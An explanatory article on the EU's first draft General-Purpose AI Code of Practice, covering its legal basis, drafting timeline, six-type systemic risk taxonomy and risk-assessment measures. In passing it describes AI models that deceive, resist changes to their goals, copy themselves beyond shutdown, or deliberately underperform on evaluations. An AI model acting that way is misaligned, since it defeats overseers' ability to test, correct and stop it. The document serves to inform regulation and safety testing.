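# The first draft of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: its systemic risk list and assessment rules (November 2024)

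## Where the draft came from and what the law required of it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It falls under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. A company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is called a provider, and a provider that signs the Code is called a Signatory.

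The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024 and runs to 36 pages. Thirteen independent experts wrote it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed them and organised the drafting. The rules on documentation and copyright cover every provider, while the other rules cover only the most capable models. The rules for the most capable models begin with a list of six systemic risks, from cyber attacks to large-scale discrimination, and then describe how a provider should look for these risks and test for them.

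### What the Act demands

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definitions. Article 3(2) defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent minor harm both qualify. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk much more narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the many products that other firms make with it.

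Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. The definition of systemic risk contains no list of harms, so a provider reading only the articles would know that it had to deal with systemic risks but have little idea which ones. Legislators put examples in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, repeats two of them: lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and trouble controlling autonomous models.

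The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can be classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Either technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions or multiplications. In its questions and answers, the Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The amount of computation used in training is at best a rough guide to a model's danger, which is presumably why legislators also empowered the Commission to change the threshold.

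Four duties follow for the provider of such a model. Article 55(1), in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, obliges it to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, along with their sources, whether these arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
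- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyber attack.

The experts copied this paragraph into their draft word for word. Working Group 2 had to spell out the first duty and the "assess" half of the second.

EU product law normally leaves such work to harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that legislators chose a code of practice instead because AI safety was a young field, few companies had the expertise to manage such models, and the duties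 were to apply twelve months after the Act came into force, far too soon for the standards bodies. Article 55(2) therefore lets providers rely on a code of practice until a standard exists. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

The Code gives a Signatory a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the experts wrote in their preamble that adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission likewise denied that the Code would create a presumption of conformity. Caroli's expectation that an approved code would work much like such a presumption therefore seems a little strong.

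Article 56 governs the content of a code. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, a page on the non-profit's reference site for the Act, gives the text with its calendar dates. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that codes cover at least the duties in Article 53, which apply to all providers, and those in Article 55. Paragraph 2 singles out four matters, two of which concern systemic risk. Point (c) is the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate". Point (d) is the way of assessing and managing them, which must be proportionate and take account of severity and probability. The experts who wrote the draft used type, nature and sources as the three headings of their risk classification. "Aim to ensure" is soft language, and Article 56 does not specify how long or exact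 a list should be, but a code without any types of risk would have omitted something legislators expressly asked for.

According to the European Commission, however, a code should not define the Act's key concepts or change the thresholds in Article 51, so the experts had to name systemic risks without redefining "systemic risk". The provisions have barely changed since. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Articles 51 and 55 and both definitions of risk unchanged. In Article 56 it changed only paragraph 6, under which the Commission, after consulting the Board, now judges whether a code is adequate. Previously, the AI Office and the Board did this together.

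### Who wrote the draft, and how they built it

The thirteen experts worked in four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, on identifying and assessing systemic risk, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, on governance inside the companies.

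The European Commission's first draft contains 22 Measures. Measures 1 to 5 apply to all providers. Working Group 2 is responsible for Measure 6, the taxonomy of systemic risks, and Measures 8 to 11, which cover risk identification, risk analysis, evidence collection and when these take place over a model's life. These five Measures fill about eight pages. Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 share Measure 7, under which each Signatory adopts a Safety and Security Framework. The Framework sets out the Signatory's policies for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the later Measures specify its contents. Measures 12 to 14 cover technical mitigation, and Measures 15 to 22 cover governance.

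Commitments come at three levels. A Measure is a general promise, a Sub-Measure spells out part of it, and a key performance indicator (KPI) is the evidence that a Signatory has kept it. For instance, Measure 11 commits Signatories to assess risk throughout the model's life, and Sub-Measure 11.3 specifies a review at least every six months while the model is in use. A KPI would help distinguish a serious review from a perfunctory one, but Working Group 2's pages contain no KPIs.

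The chairs called their text "light in detail" and gave three reasons. They wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first, they had had "insufficient time" to work out detailed proposals carefully, and they meant to settle the details last so that these would reflect the latest developments. They added that KPIs were missing because time was short and the draft was general, and that they had made no final decision to leave them out. They also put questions to their readers, in seven boxes in Working Group 2's part alone. Some were very basic, such as what makes a risk systemic.

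Proportionality gets the most space of the six drafting principles at the front of the document. A commitment should be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and its burden should not be excessive for what it achieves. The chairs wanted stricter rules for graver risks, and also for uncertain risks of severe harm. They suggested "if-then" requirements, under which mitigations Y must be in place if an assessment finds that a model has capability X, with KPIs Z to guide them. This scheme depends heavily on Working Group 2's part, because a test that misses a capability never triggers the safeguard. The chairs also wanted Sub-Measures specific enough for a provider to know how to satisfy them, yet quick to update as the technology changed. These goals are in tension, so the chairs proposed referring providers to sources that others keep current, such as incident databases and risk registers.

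The draft also applied proportionality to the size of the provider, with simpler ways for small firms to comply where appropriate. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a technology trade association, complained in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), its statement on the second draft, that legislators had already rejected different treatment for smaller and larger developers. This is hard to reconcile with Article 56(5), which says that KPIs and reporting commitments "shall reflect differences in size and capacity" between participants. The objection is stronger for the Measures and Sub-Measures, which Article 56(5) does not mention but which the chairs of Working Groups 2 to 4 also wanted to tailor to size.

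The same chairs assumed that only a few models, from a few providers, would carry systemic risk. They warned that if this changed, later drafts might need significant revision, perhaps with tiers that put the heaviest duties on the riskiest models. The assumption was reasonable for 2024, and CSIS also counted only "a handful of models" above the threshold. However, a fixed amount of computation gets cheaper every year, so more models could cross the threshold over time. The Commission can raise it, but it was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

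### Five weeks from the first draft to the second

The experts had nearly 430 submissions to draw on from a public consultation that the AI Office ran from the end of July to 18 September 2024. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September. According to CSIS, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants, industry 21 per cent and model providers 4 per cent. The experts began drafting in October and had about six weeks to finish.

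The process sped up further after the first draft was published on 14 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the working groups were to meet from 18 to 21 November and the plenary on 22 November. Written comments were due by noon on 28 November. The chairs received 354 comments, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the second draft appeared on 19 December.

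On the same day, CCIA Europe protested that stakeholders had been given "only 10 days" to review the first draft, and said it was unclear how anyone could have taken account of hundreds of responses "within two weeks". The published dates only partly support the complaint. The review period ran from 14 to 28 November, which is fourteen days, or ten working days if one includes the last, when comments closed at noon. The working groups or the plenary met on five of those ten days. The second figure is harder to defend, because three weeks, or fifteen working days, passed between the deadline for comments and the new draft. The chairs may have finished their text some days before it was published, which would bring the figure closer to two weeks, but CCIA Europe offered no evidence that they did.

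The schedule looks tight even with the corrected figures. Fifteen working days for 354 submissions means about 24 a day, and in the same weeks the chairs also presented their work to the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament. Caroli, writing for CSIS about the first draft, was more positive and thought such a clear timetable would help organisations plan their part. Caroli also noted that model providers had their own workshops, and expected the frankest exchanges to happen there. If so, the short deadline was probably less of a burden for the large developers than for a small charity or a university group with one written submission to make.

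The chairs and their critics largely agreed that the work needed more time. In the first draft, the chairs wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation, "both externally and internally". Most of the time pressure came from the AI Act. Article 56(9) required a finished code by 2 May 2025 (the chairs wrote 1 May), nine months after the law came into force, and two of those months had passed before drafting began. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules. The comment period for the second draft was longer, running to 15 January 2025, although it included Christmas. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

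## The six systemic risks and how the draft classified them

Measure 6 of the first draft classifies systemic risks by type, nature and source. It commits Signatories to "draw from the elements of this taxonomy" when they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The type is the risk itself, such as a cyber attack. The nature is a set of attributes, such as speed and intent, that affect how a provider should assess and mitigate the risk. The sources are whatever gives rise to the risk, such as something the model can do or the way the provider releases the model.

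According to a short preamble, the taxonomy was not exhaustive and would change as science and society did. In cases of doubt, readers should interpret it in light of each risk's severity and probability and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act's duties in this area apply to models, but people mostly use models through systems such as chatbots. The draft would therefore require a provider that runs such systems itself to take them into account.

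Much of the draft's list of systemic risks has a basis in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the legislators' own examples of systemic risk, many of which "international approaches have so far identified". *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), from the law firm Freshfields, said that the draft's types went beyond the risks in the Act and seemed to follow international sources such as the G7 code of conduct. Caroli, writing for CSIS, found the elements of the taxonomy already hinted at in Recital 110. Comparing the draft with the recital mostly supports Caroli. Five of the six types have a recognisable counterpart in the recital, and the automation of AI research has a distant one, in a phrase about models training other models.

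### The six types

Cyber offence covers risks from "offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation", meaning finding flaws in software or using them to break in. The experts set no minimum scale and named no targets. Security teams look for the same flaws to repair them, and the experts did not distinguish a model that helps with this work from one that endangers a hospital.

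The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers "dual-use science", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and hostile uses, where it enables attacks with such weapons. The help may come at any stage from design to use. The entry sets no threshold for how much help counts. A model that repeats a microbiology textbook gives a would-be attacker some help, though probably little more than a library would. Recital 110 mentions the lowering of "barriers to entry", which at least suggests a comparison with what the attacker could do without the model. The draft omits that phrase and gives no other hint of a baseline.

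The draft describes loss of control in a single line: "Issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models." It does not define "control" or "powerful", or specify who has lost control. The description seems to cover both a user who cannot stop an agent halfway through a task, which is inconvenient or perhaps expensive, and a provider that cannot shut down a model that is copying itself, which is far more serious.

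The experts wrote that using models to automate AI research and development could greatly speed up AI development and so lead to "unpredictable developments" of further models with systemic risk. They did not specify how much of the research a model must do, or with how little supervision. Presumably they meant more than an engineer accepting a model's suggestions while writing training code, although that is already a use of the model for AI development.

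Persuasion and manipulation is the longest and loosest entry. It covers large-scale persuasion and manipulation, as well as large-scale disinformation (deliberate falsehood) and misinformation (falsehood spread without intent to deceive) with risks to democratic values and human rights. The examples are election interference, loss of trust in the media, and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Someone has to carry out election interference, whereas knowledge could become more uniform simply because millions of people put their questions to the same few models. The entry also doesn't distinguish manipulation from the persuasion that all advertisers and honest political campaigns attempt.

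Large-scale discrimination covers "illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The word "illegal" gives this type a firmer test than the others have, since Europe has a body of discrimination law, but it also makes the entry narrower than Recital 110's "harmful bias and discrimination". Illegality usually depends on how the model is used. An employer or a bank makes the unlawful decision, often through another firm's product built on the model, so the model's provider may never see it. The experts did not define "large-scale", a qualifier that the digital rights group CDT (2024) called unnecessary.

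Signatories "will treat" these six as systemic risks. They "may identify" others, and the draft suggests major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, along with any other large-scale harm to a list of interests that runs from public health to human agency. This split does not closely follow the legislators' emphasis. Recital 110 begins with major accidents, which the draft made optional. It also mentions disinformation and harm to privacy together, but only disinformation is on the main list.

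Two passages in the draft narrow the difference between "will" and "may". Sub-Measure 8.1 has Signatories determine which risks are "particularly relevant" to their model, so risks on the main list are not guaranteed equal attention for every model. The Code's preamble also states that providers remain responsible for systemic risks as they emerge, even where the Measures have gaps. A Signatory that ignored mass surveillance would therefore meet its commitment under Measure 6 but might still breach Article 55.

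*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), an academic survey from the same month, gives some idea of what else the experts could have listed. It identified 13 categories of systemic risk in 86 documents, selected from an initial 1,781. The categories cover every type of risk in the draft except automated research. They also include damage to the economy and the environment, which appear only in the experts' optional sentence, and concentration of power and harms to non-humans, which Measure 6 does not name. The survey is better evidence of the range of risks academics had described than of how dangerous those risks are, because Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of them were plausible.

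### Nature

The experts listed eight attributes:

- origin: the model's capabilities, or the way the provider distributes it;
- the actor driving the risk: a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent, or nobody in particular;
- intent: deliberate or not, with misalignment (a model pursuing something its makers did not intend) on the unintentional side;
- novelty: whether the risk has a precedent;
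- probability-severity ratio: likely but minor, unlikely but grave, or "high expected impact";
- velocity: gradual, sudden or continuously changing;
- visibility: open or hidden while the harm unfolds;
- course of events: a straight line, a feedback loop, a compound of several events, or a chain reaction.

Such attributes would affect when a provider needs to look for a risk. If harm arrives suddenly and out of sight, the provider has to find the danger before release, because there will be little chance to react afterwards. Providers can rely more on monitoring after release when harm builds slowly and in the open.

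"Ratio" is an odd name because the experts seem to have meant expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming ten million people has an expected harm of 10,000 people, the same as the certainty of harming 10,000. A provider could label the first risk either "high-impact low-probability" or "high expected impact". The experts warned that the values were not mutually exclusive, so this overlap is not a contradiction, but it means that the label cannot rank one risk above another.

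The eight attributes describing a risk's nature also have gaps. "Origin" omits a model's tendencies, although they form a whole group among the sources of risk. No attribute records whether people could undo the harm, which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added in December 2024. The first draft also leaves unclear what Signatories must do with the attributes. Sub-Measure 8.1 requires them to use the listed types of risk but lets them decide whether to refer to the rest of the taxonomy. Sub-Measure 9.2 gives them a definite task for sources but none for nature.

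### Sources

The experts sorted sources, which may act "alone or in combination", into three groups.

Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do, such as offensive hacking, long-horizon planning, self-replication and "situational awareness", which usually means that a model understands its own circumstances, for example that it is being tested. The experts acknowledged that many of these capabilities are also important for beneficial uses. An assistant needs to plan ahead, for example, so "dangerous" is a slightly unfair label.

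Dangerous propensities are tendencies in how a model behaves, such as bias, confabulation (inventing facts and presenting them as true) and resistance to attempts to change its goals. Deception appears in both groups. The repetition is useful because a model could pass a test of its ability to deceive and fail a test of its inclination to do so, or the reverse. A tester can check the ability by instructing the model to deceive, but the inclination only shows when nobody has asked it to.

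The remaining group, "model affordances and socio-technical context", covers what a model's surroundings allow it or its users to do. It includes access to tools, the number of users, the ease of removing a model's guardrails, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Legislators had already put several of these factors in Recital 110. A provider chooses which tools to connect and whether to let people download the model, but it can do little about another factor, "societal vulnerability", except take it into account before making those choices.

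### An election campaign, classified

The scheme can be applied to a covert influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two such operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used the company's models and hid behind fake journalists and a think tank. The Iranian operators planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Suppose a state agency runs a similar campaign to sway a national election, using a model that anyone can access by opening an account.

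The type is easy: persuasion and manipulation, with election interference as a named example.

The nature of the risk is harder to classify. The actor is a state and the intent is deliberate. The origin is both capability and distribution, because the agency needs fluent text and easy access. The risk has precedents. *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, on the Italian legal website Filodiritto, mentions accusations that pro-Russian campaigns used TikTok to influence an election in Romania, which was then annulled. Velocity is probably gradual, though a fake video on the eve of the vote would be sudden. Visibility is mixed, because everyone can read the articles but their authorship is hidden. To fill in the probability-severity ratio, the provider must first estimate how likely the campaign is to succeed and how much damage it would do.

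The provider would identify persuasion and scalability as sources of risk among the model's capabilities, and the release strategy, the number of users and society's vulnerability as sources in its context. Propensities contribute little when the model only does what the agency requests.

That changes if other models repeat the story. In *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, Jessica Brandt describes a Russia-linked fake video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its falsehoods. The video's makers acted on purpose, but nobody had to intend the repetition, which stems from the tools' lack of reliability. The episode is therefore both intentional and unintentional, with a different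 set of sources for each part, and its course of events looks more like a chain reaction than a straight line.

The exercise suggests that the provider should test how persuasive the model is. It should look for coordinated accounts as well as false statements, because the campaign hides who is writing. It should also expect tests of the model in isolation to miss much of the danger, which depends on access and on what other systems repeat.

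The experts did not specify how many articles or readers make a campaign "large-scale". Filodiritto complained that even the more detailed second draft left providers significant room to decide whether the threshold for election manipulation had been met, and the complaint applies even more to the November text. The scheme also includes no comparison with what the agency could have done without the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this difference "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Even a good measure of uplift might not show how serious the risk is. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) says that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion. A provider could complete every heading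 of Measure 6 correctly and still not know whether a campaign threatened democracy or reached almost no one.

### Where risks and sources overlap

In the election example, persuasion is both the type of risk and one of its sources. Most of the list has the same problem. Cyber offence is a type, and "cyber-offensive capabilities" are a source. Weapons risks have a matching capability, and large-scale discrimination has a matching propensity, bias. The automation of AI research, another type, consists mostly of two capabilities, self-improvement and the ability to train other models.

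The Act defines risk through the probability and severity of harm, and a capability has neither until someone describes what could go wrong. A test can show that a model finds software flaws, but the risk is what someone might do with that capability, such as criminals using the model to shut down a power grid. A provider can at least try to estimate how likely and how bad that would be. The first draft defined cyber offence as "risks related to offensive cyber capabilities", which names a capability but no harm. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves".

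The automation of research is the clearest misfit because it does harm indirectly, through the other risks. Faster research could produce models whose abilities nobody has had time to test, and one of those models might then help with a cyber attack, for example, or escape control. A provider that added up its risks type by type would therefore count the same cyber attack twice.

There is still a decent argument for listing automated research among the types of systemic risk. AI development could suddenly accelerate faster than the Code's assessments can track, so a provider that waited for signs of a specific harm might look too late. Moving automated research to the list of sources would have made the scheme tidier, but it would also have weakened the commitment, because signatories "will treat" the types as systemic risks and only "consider" the sources "particularly relevant".

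Like the experts, Uuk and colleagues list some categories of risk that could be classified differently. One is "irreversible change", which sounds more like an attribute that many risks could share. Another is "governance", meaning failures of regulation, which could as easily be a source of other harms.

### What the chairs asked their readers

One of the three open questions in a box in Measure 6 was which considerations or criteria make a risk systemic. The statutory definition does not settle much, though the question is an odd one to find beneath a list of six systemic risks. Part of the difficulty is that the term is borrowed. In finance, as Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty*, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system through its internal connections, as when one institution's failure brings down others. The AI Act widens the term considerably by also covering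 harm that arises from models' interaction with society.

Some of the six types fit the financial meaning of systemic risk better than others. A cyber attack that spreads through widely shared software fits well, but large-scale discrimination may consist of many separate decisions, none of which causes the next. Some of the six should arguably be removed if a systemic risk must involve a chain reaction. If scale alone is enough, it is hard to see why the draft made major accidents optional. Carey argues that the Act leaves key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to private companies, and a code without criteria would have done little to change that.

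The chairs also asked which risks they should add first to the "main taxonomy". In practice, adding a risk would change "may" to "will" for that risk. The choice of risks depends on the criteria, so readers had to answer both questions at once.

In the last question, the chairs asked how the taxonomy should address AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their agreement. The wording suggests that the taxonomy should cover both, but neither appears anywhere else in Measure 6. Caroli, for CSIS, noted that both topics were extremely sensitive and prominent in public debate, which may explain why the chairs gave them a separate question but did not do the same for major accidents.

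The harm is clear, but it is uncertain where it belongs in the scheme. Recital 110 supports including the material because it lists the dissemination of illegal content as an example of systemic risk. Article 3(65) weighs against including it, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker image generator can produce a convincing fake. To make this a seventh type, the chairs would have needed to show that the most capable models make the problem substantially worse. They could have made it an optional addition without showing this, but a Signatory could then have left it out.

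## How providers were to assess the risks

Measures 7 to 11 set out what a provider would do about the risks on the list. For example, a hypothetical company that has signed the Code plans to train a large model called Heron and sell it as a programming assistant. A model that is good at finding flaws in its customers' code will probably also be good at finding them in other people's, so the company has to deal with the risk of cyber offence.

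### The framework and the choice of risks

Under Measure 7 of the European Commission's first draft, a company first writes a Safety and Security Framework covering all its models with systemic risk, then records the results for each model in a separate Safety and Security Report. Brundage and Ball (2024), in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, likened the Framework to the "responsible scaling policies" that some AI developers already had. They supported it but would have dropped the reports and had companies update the Framework with what they learned. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept both documents. This seems right, because a regulator who wants to know about one model needs that model's test results, and a policy for several models is an awkward place to put them.

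Under Measure 8, the company chooses the systemic risks "particularly relevant" to Heron. Cyber offence clearly qualifies, but the company might have argued that weapons risks did not matter for a programming assistant. The experts removed most of this discretion in December, when they committed Signatories to include every listed risk. ACT | The App Association's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a trade group's reply to the official survey, instead called for covering only foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases". The Act's definition of systemic risk already includes foreseeability, but not intended use. Intended use is a poor test for misuse risks, since no company intends its programming assistant to be used for extortion.

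### From pathways to tiers

Measure 9 begins with pathways, the chains of events that lead from a model to a harm. In one pathway, a criminal with little training asks Heron to find a flaw in the remote-access software that hospitals use. Heron finds one and writes a working attack, which the criminal uses to lock patient records and demand a ransom. Another pathway starts with the theft of Heron itself. The company has to estimate the probability of each pathway. The first draft called for "robust" methods without naming any. In December the experts suggested risk modelling and accepted qualitative as well as numerical estimates.

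Next, the company links each pathway to its sources and gives each source a systemic risk indicator, a sign that the pathway may be open. The experts gave no examples, but for the hospital attack, one source is the ability to exploit flaws, and the indicator might be that Heron breaks into a test network built like a hospital's. Another source is the ease of removing Heron's guardrails, and the indicator might be that a tester removes them in an afternoon.

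The company then sorts these sources into tiers of severity. At least one tier must mark risk that is "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", and each provider was to decide for itself where that tier began. This decision matters because Measure 12 requires safeguards that at least keep risk below the intolerable level. One provider might set the threshold at a model that lets a novice carry out an attack they could not manage alone. Another might set it at a model that breaks into a well-defended network without human help. With the same test results, Heron could be above the first threshold and well below the second. The provider with the higher threshold would need fewer safeguards and could release sooner, so commercial pressure favours high thresholds. But Measure 22 would have providers publish the Framework, with redactions, so that outsiders could object.

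Writing for CSIS, Caroli contrasted AI with aviation, energy and telecoms, where intolerable levels of risk are known, measurable and widely accepted. AI had nothing similar, and Caroli expected the draft's tiers to influence later standards.

The chairs asked what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. ACT | The App Association proposed "low", "medium" and "high" and would have kept "severity", but these labels don't define where one tier ends and the next begins. The Dutch organisation ALLAI objected to the phrase "substantial systemic risk" elsewhere in the draft, arguing that all systemic risks are substantial and that nobody can sort them into degrees of significance. If that were true, tiers would make no sense, and a provider would have to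 treat every model that posed any systemic risk in the same way.

In the second draft the experts switched to "risk tiers", which providers could define by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale and type of use. Providers still set their own unacceptable tier, but they had to justify it, follow any AI Office guidance and, where possible, use a scale comparable with other Signatories'. The sample KPI was weaker, because it measured only the share of identified risks with an unacceptable tier and an explanation. A provider could meet the 100 per cent target even if it set that tier far too high. In January, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) asked for tiers that take account of both likelihood and severity. This would match the Act's definition of risk, though the likelihood of an unprecedented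 attack is largely a guess.

The experts also added a separate step called risk evaluation, in which the provider compares its analysis with its tiers and decides whether the risk, including any that remains after safeguards, is acceptable. The November draft had described the tiers and the evidence but had no step in which the provider compared them.

Under Sub-Measure 9.4, companies were to give best-effort estimates of when they expected to develop a model that would trigger their indicators. Safeguards take time to build, so even a rough date is useful. The December version allowed ranges and probabilities in place of dates and added intermediate milestones to watch for.

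### Gathering the evidence

Some evidence is available before a model exists. Sub-Measure 10.1 calls this evidence "model-agnostic" and includes in it literature reviews, studies of competitors' models and forecasts of general trends. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, argued in *EU AI Act* (2024) that most systemic risk assessment should be based on such evidence. It reasoned that choices about training data and deployment usually matter more than small gains on a benchmark. That is plausible for discrimination but less convincing for cyber offence, where a new model may do something that no earlier model could, and only tests of that model would reveal it.

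Sub-Measure 10.2 requires "best-in-class evaluations". The methods include sets of questions, human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it. Qualified evaluators must run the tests, in more depth where the risk is greater or less certain.

ALLAI called the references to "best-in-class" evaluations "vague, underspecified and unhelpful". It feared that a provider with little safety expertise would run minimal tests and believe it had met the standard. It also warned that the best current test could soon be obsolete. The chairs had themselves asked how to tell whether an evaluation suited a model and was thorough enough. ACT | The App Association pointed to international risk management standards such as ISO's, which ALLAI considered insufficient for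 risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from a professional society for computing, recommended involving technical and non-technical experts in the relevant field and making evaluations measurable, reproducible and auditable. Brundage and Ball doubted that anyone could settle by April 2025 what makes a good evaluation.

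The experts replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art", which they defined as a method that most AI safety researchers would accept as one of the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. Nobody polls these researchers, so it would remain unclear whether some methods qualify. But the new text also excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models already score so high that the results are of little use, and it had providers review their evaluations every six months. These changes address ALLAI's worry about obsolescence fairly well.

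A provider could do less testing if its model closely resembled one already being used safely. Brundage and Ball thought this unfair to the company that released the first such model, since its precautions might be why the model had caused no harm. They proposed measuring each model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from models already available. The December definition of a "similar model" partly met the objection by requiring the safety mitigations to match as well as the capabilities. A company that copied a model but left out its safeguards could therefore not rely on that model's safety record, though the first company would still have to pay for the most extensive tests.

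**Rigour.** Sub-Measure 10.3 requires "high scientific rigour", and the chairs asked what the gold standard was and when a provider might depart from it. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee advised against relying on a single gold standard. It suggested a set of features to check regularly, such as whether others can verify the findings and whether the researchers have competing interests. The experts did define rigour by several features in December:

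- internal validity: the result is true within the test. If Heron had already seen the test's puzzles in training, a high score would prove little;
- external validity: the result holds outside the test. Solving puzzles may not mean that Heron can break into a real network;
- reproducibility: other researchers get the same result with the same data and methods;
- portability: other researchers can easily run the test themselves.

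The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee counted this among the eight of its twelve recommendations that appeared in the second draft. The draft's approach is similar, but its definition does not include competing interests.

**Elicitation.** Heron may fail to write an attack when a tester gives it one plain prompt, but a criminal with better prompts and a few tools would succeed. Sub-Measure 10.4 therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full ability, for example through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). In December the experts added that this effort should match what realistic attackers could do. They also told providers to guard against models that deliberately underperform, and to leave a considerable safety margin for abilities the tests had missed.

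Under Sub-Measure 10.5, a provider would test its model both in a typical product, such as a code editor, and in a system that reveals its "maximum potential" to pose systemic risk, perhaps one with hacking tools and no filters. The chairs asked how this could work for providers that release open-source models or sell only to other businesses, since they may never see the finished product. In December they answered that such a provider would use its licence terms to make its customers run the evaluation. That could work for business customers with a contract, but it suits open-source models badly because anyone can download them and, as CDT noted in another context, most open-source licences do not restrict use. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee complained more broadly that much of the draft depended on how other firms deployed a model. It wanted the experts either to confine the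 Code to providers or to give deployers more seats in the working groups.

Providers must also look for risks they have not thought of. Sub-Measure 10.7 gives the example of open-ended red teaming, in which outsiders attack the model without a fixed list of goals. ACT | The App Association wanted to delete the example because the method would not suit every assessment, though the draft already allowed for that by introducing the example with "such as". The experts kept red teaming in the December draft, but they dropped the requirement for "significant amounts" of exploratory work and tied the amount to the provider's size and the risk.

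Under Sub-Measure 10.8, Signatories were to "strive" to make good tests and tools widely accessible. The chairs asked which channels could do this without overloading safety researchers, and whether small firms would benefit most. ACT | The App Association said small firms would benefit. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee suggested working with the British and American AI safety institutes, and CDT wanted a firmer duty, with open-source tools wherever reasonably possible. In the second draft, the experts made sharing best practices a commitment but kept "strive" for tools. They named the network of safety institutes as a possible channel and told providers to consider hiring extra staff for the work. They did not require open-source release.

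### When to test

Before training, the company updates its Framework and gets its evaluators ready. During training, it collects evidence at "regular milestones", such as every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used, adjusted for more efficient algorithms).

Suppose that Heron's training passes 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold, and ends at 6.4 × 10^26, with no change in efficiency. Checking at every fourfold increase would mean three checks after the threshold, at 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26. Checking at every doubling would mean six. On the fourfold schedule, three quarters of all the computation falls between the second check and the third, so if Heron acquired a dangerous skill early in that stretch, the company might not notice until the end. The fourfold step was only an example. A company that chose tenfold steps could call those regular too, and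 would check Heron once, at 10^26.

In December, the experts changed the example to "every two- to four-fold increase" and suggested closer checks late in training. They also required extra evidence before the next milestone if a model seemed to be approaching a high tier. They added an assessment just before deployment, which Measure 11 had lacked, and it also covered use inside the company.

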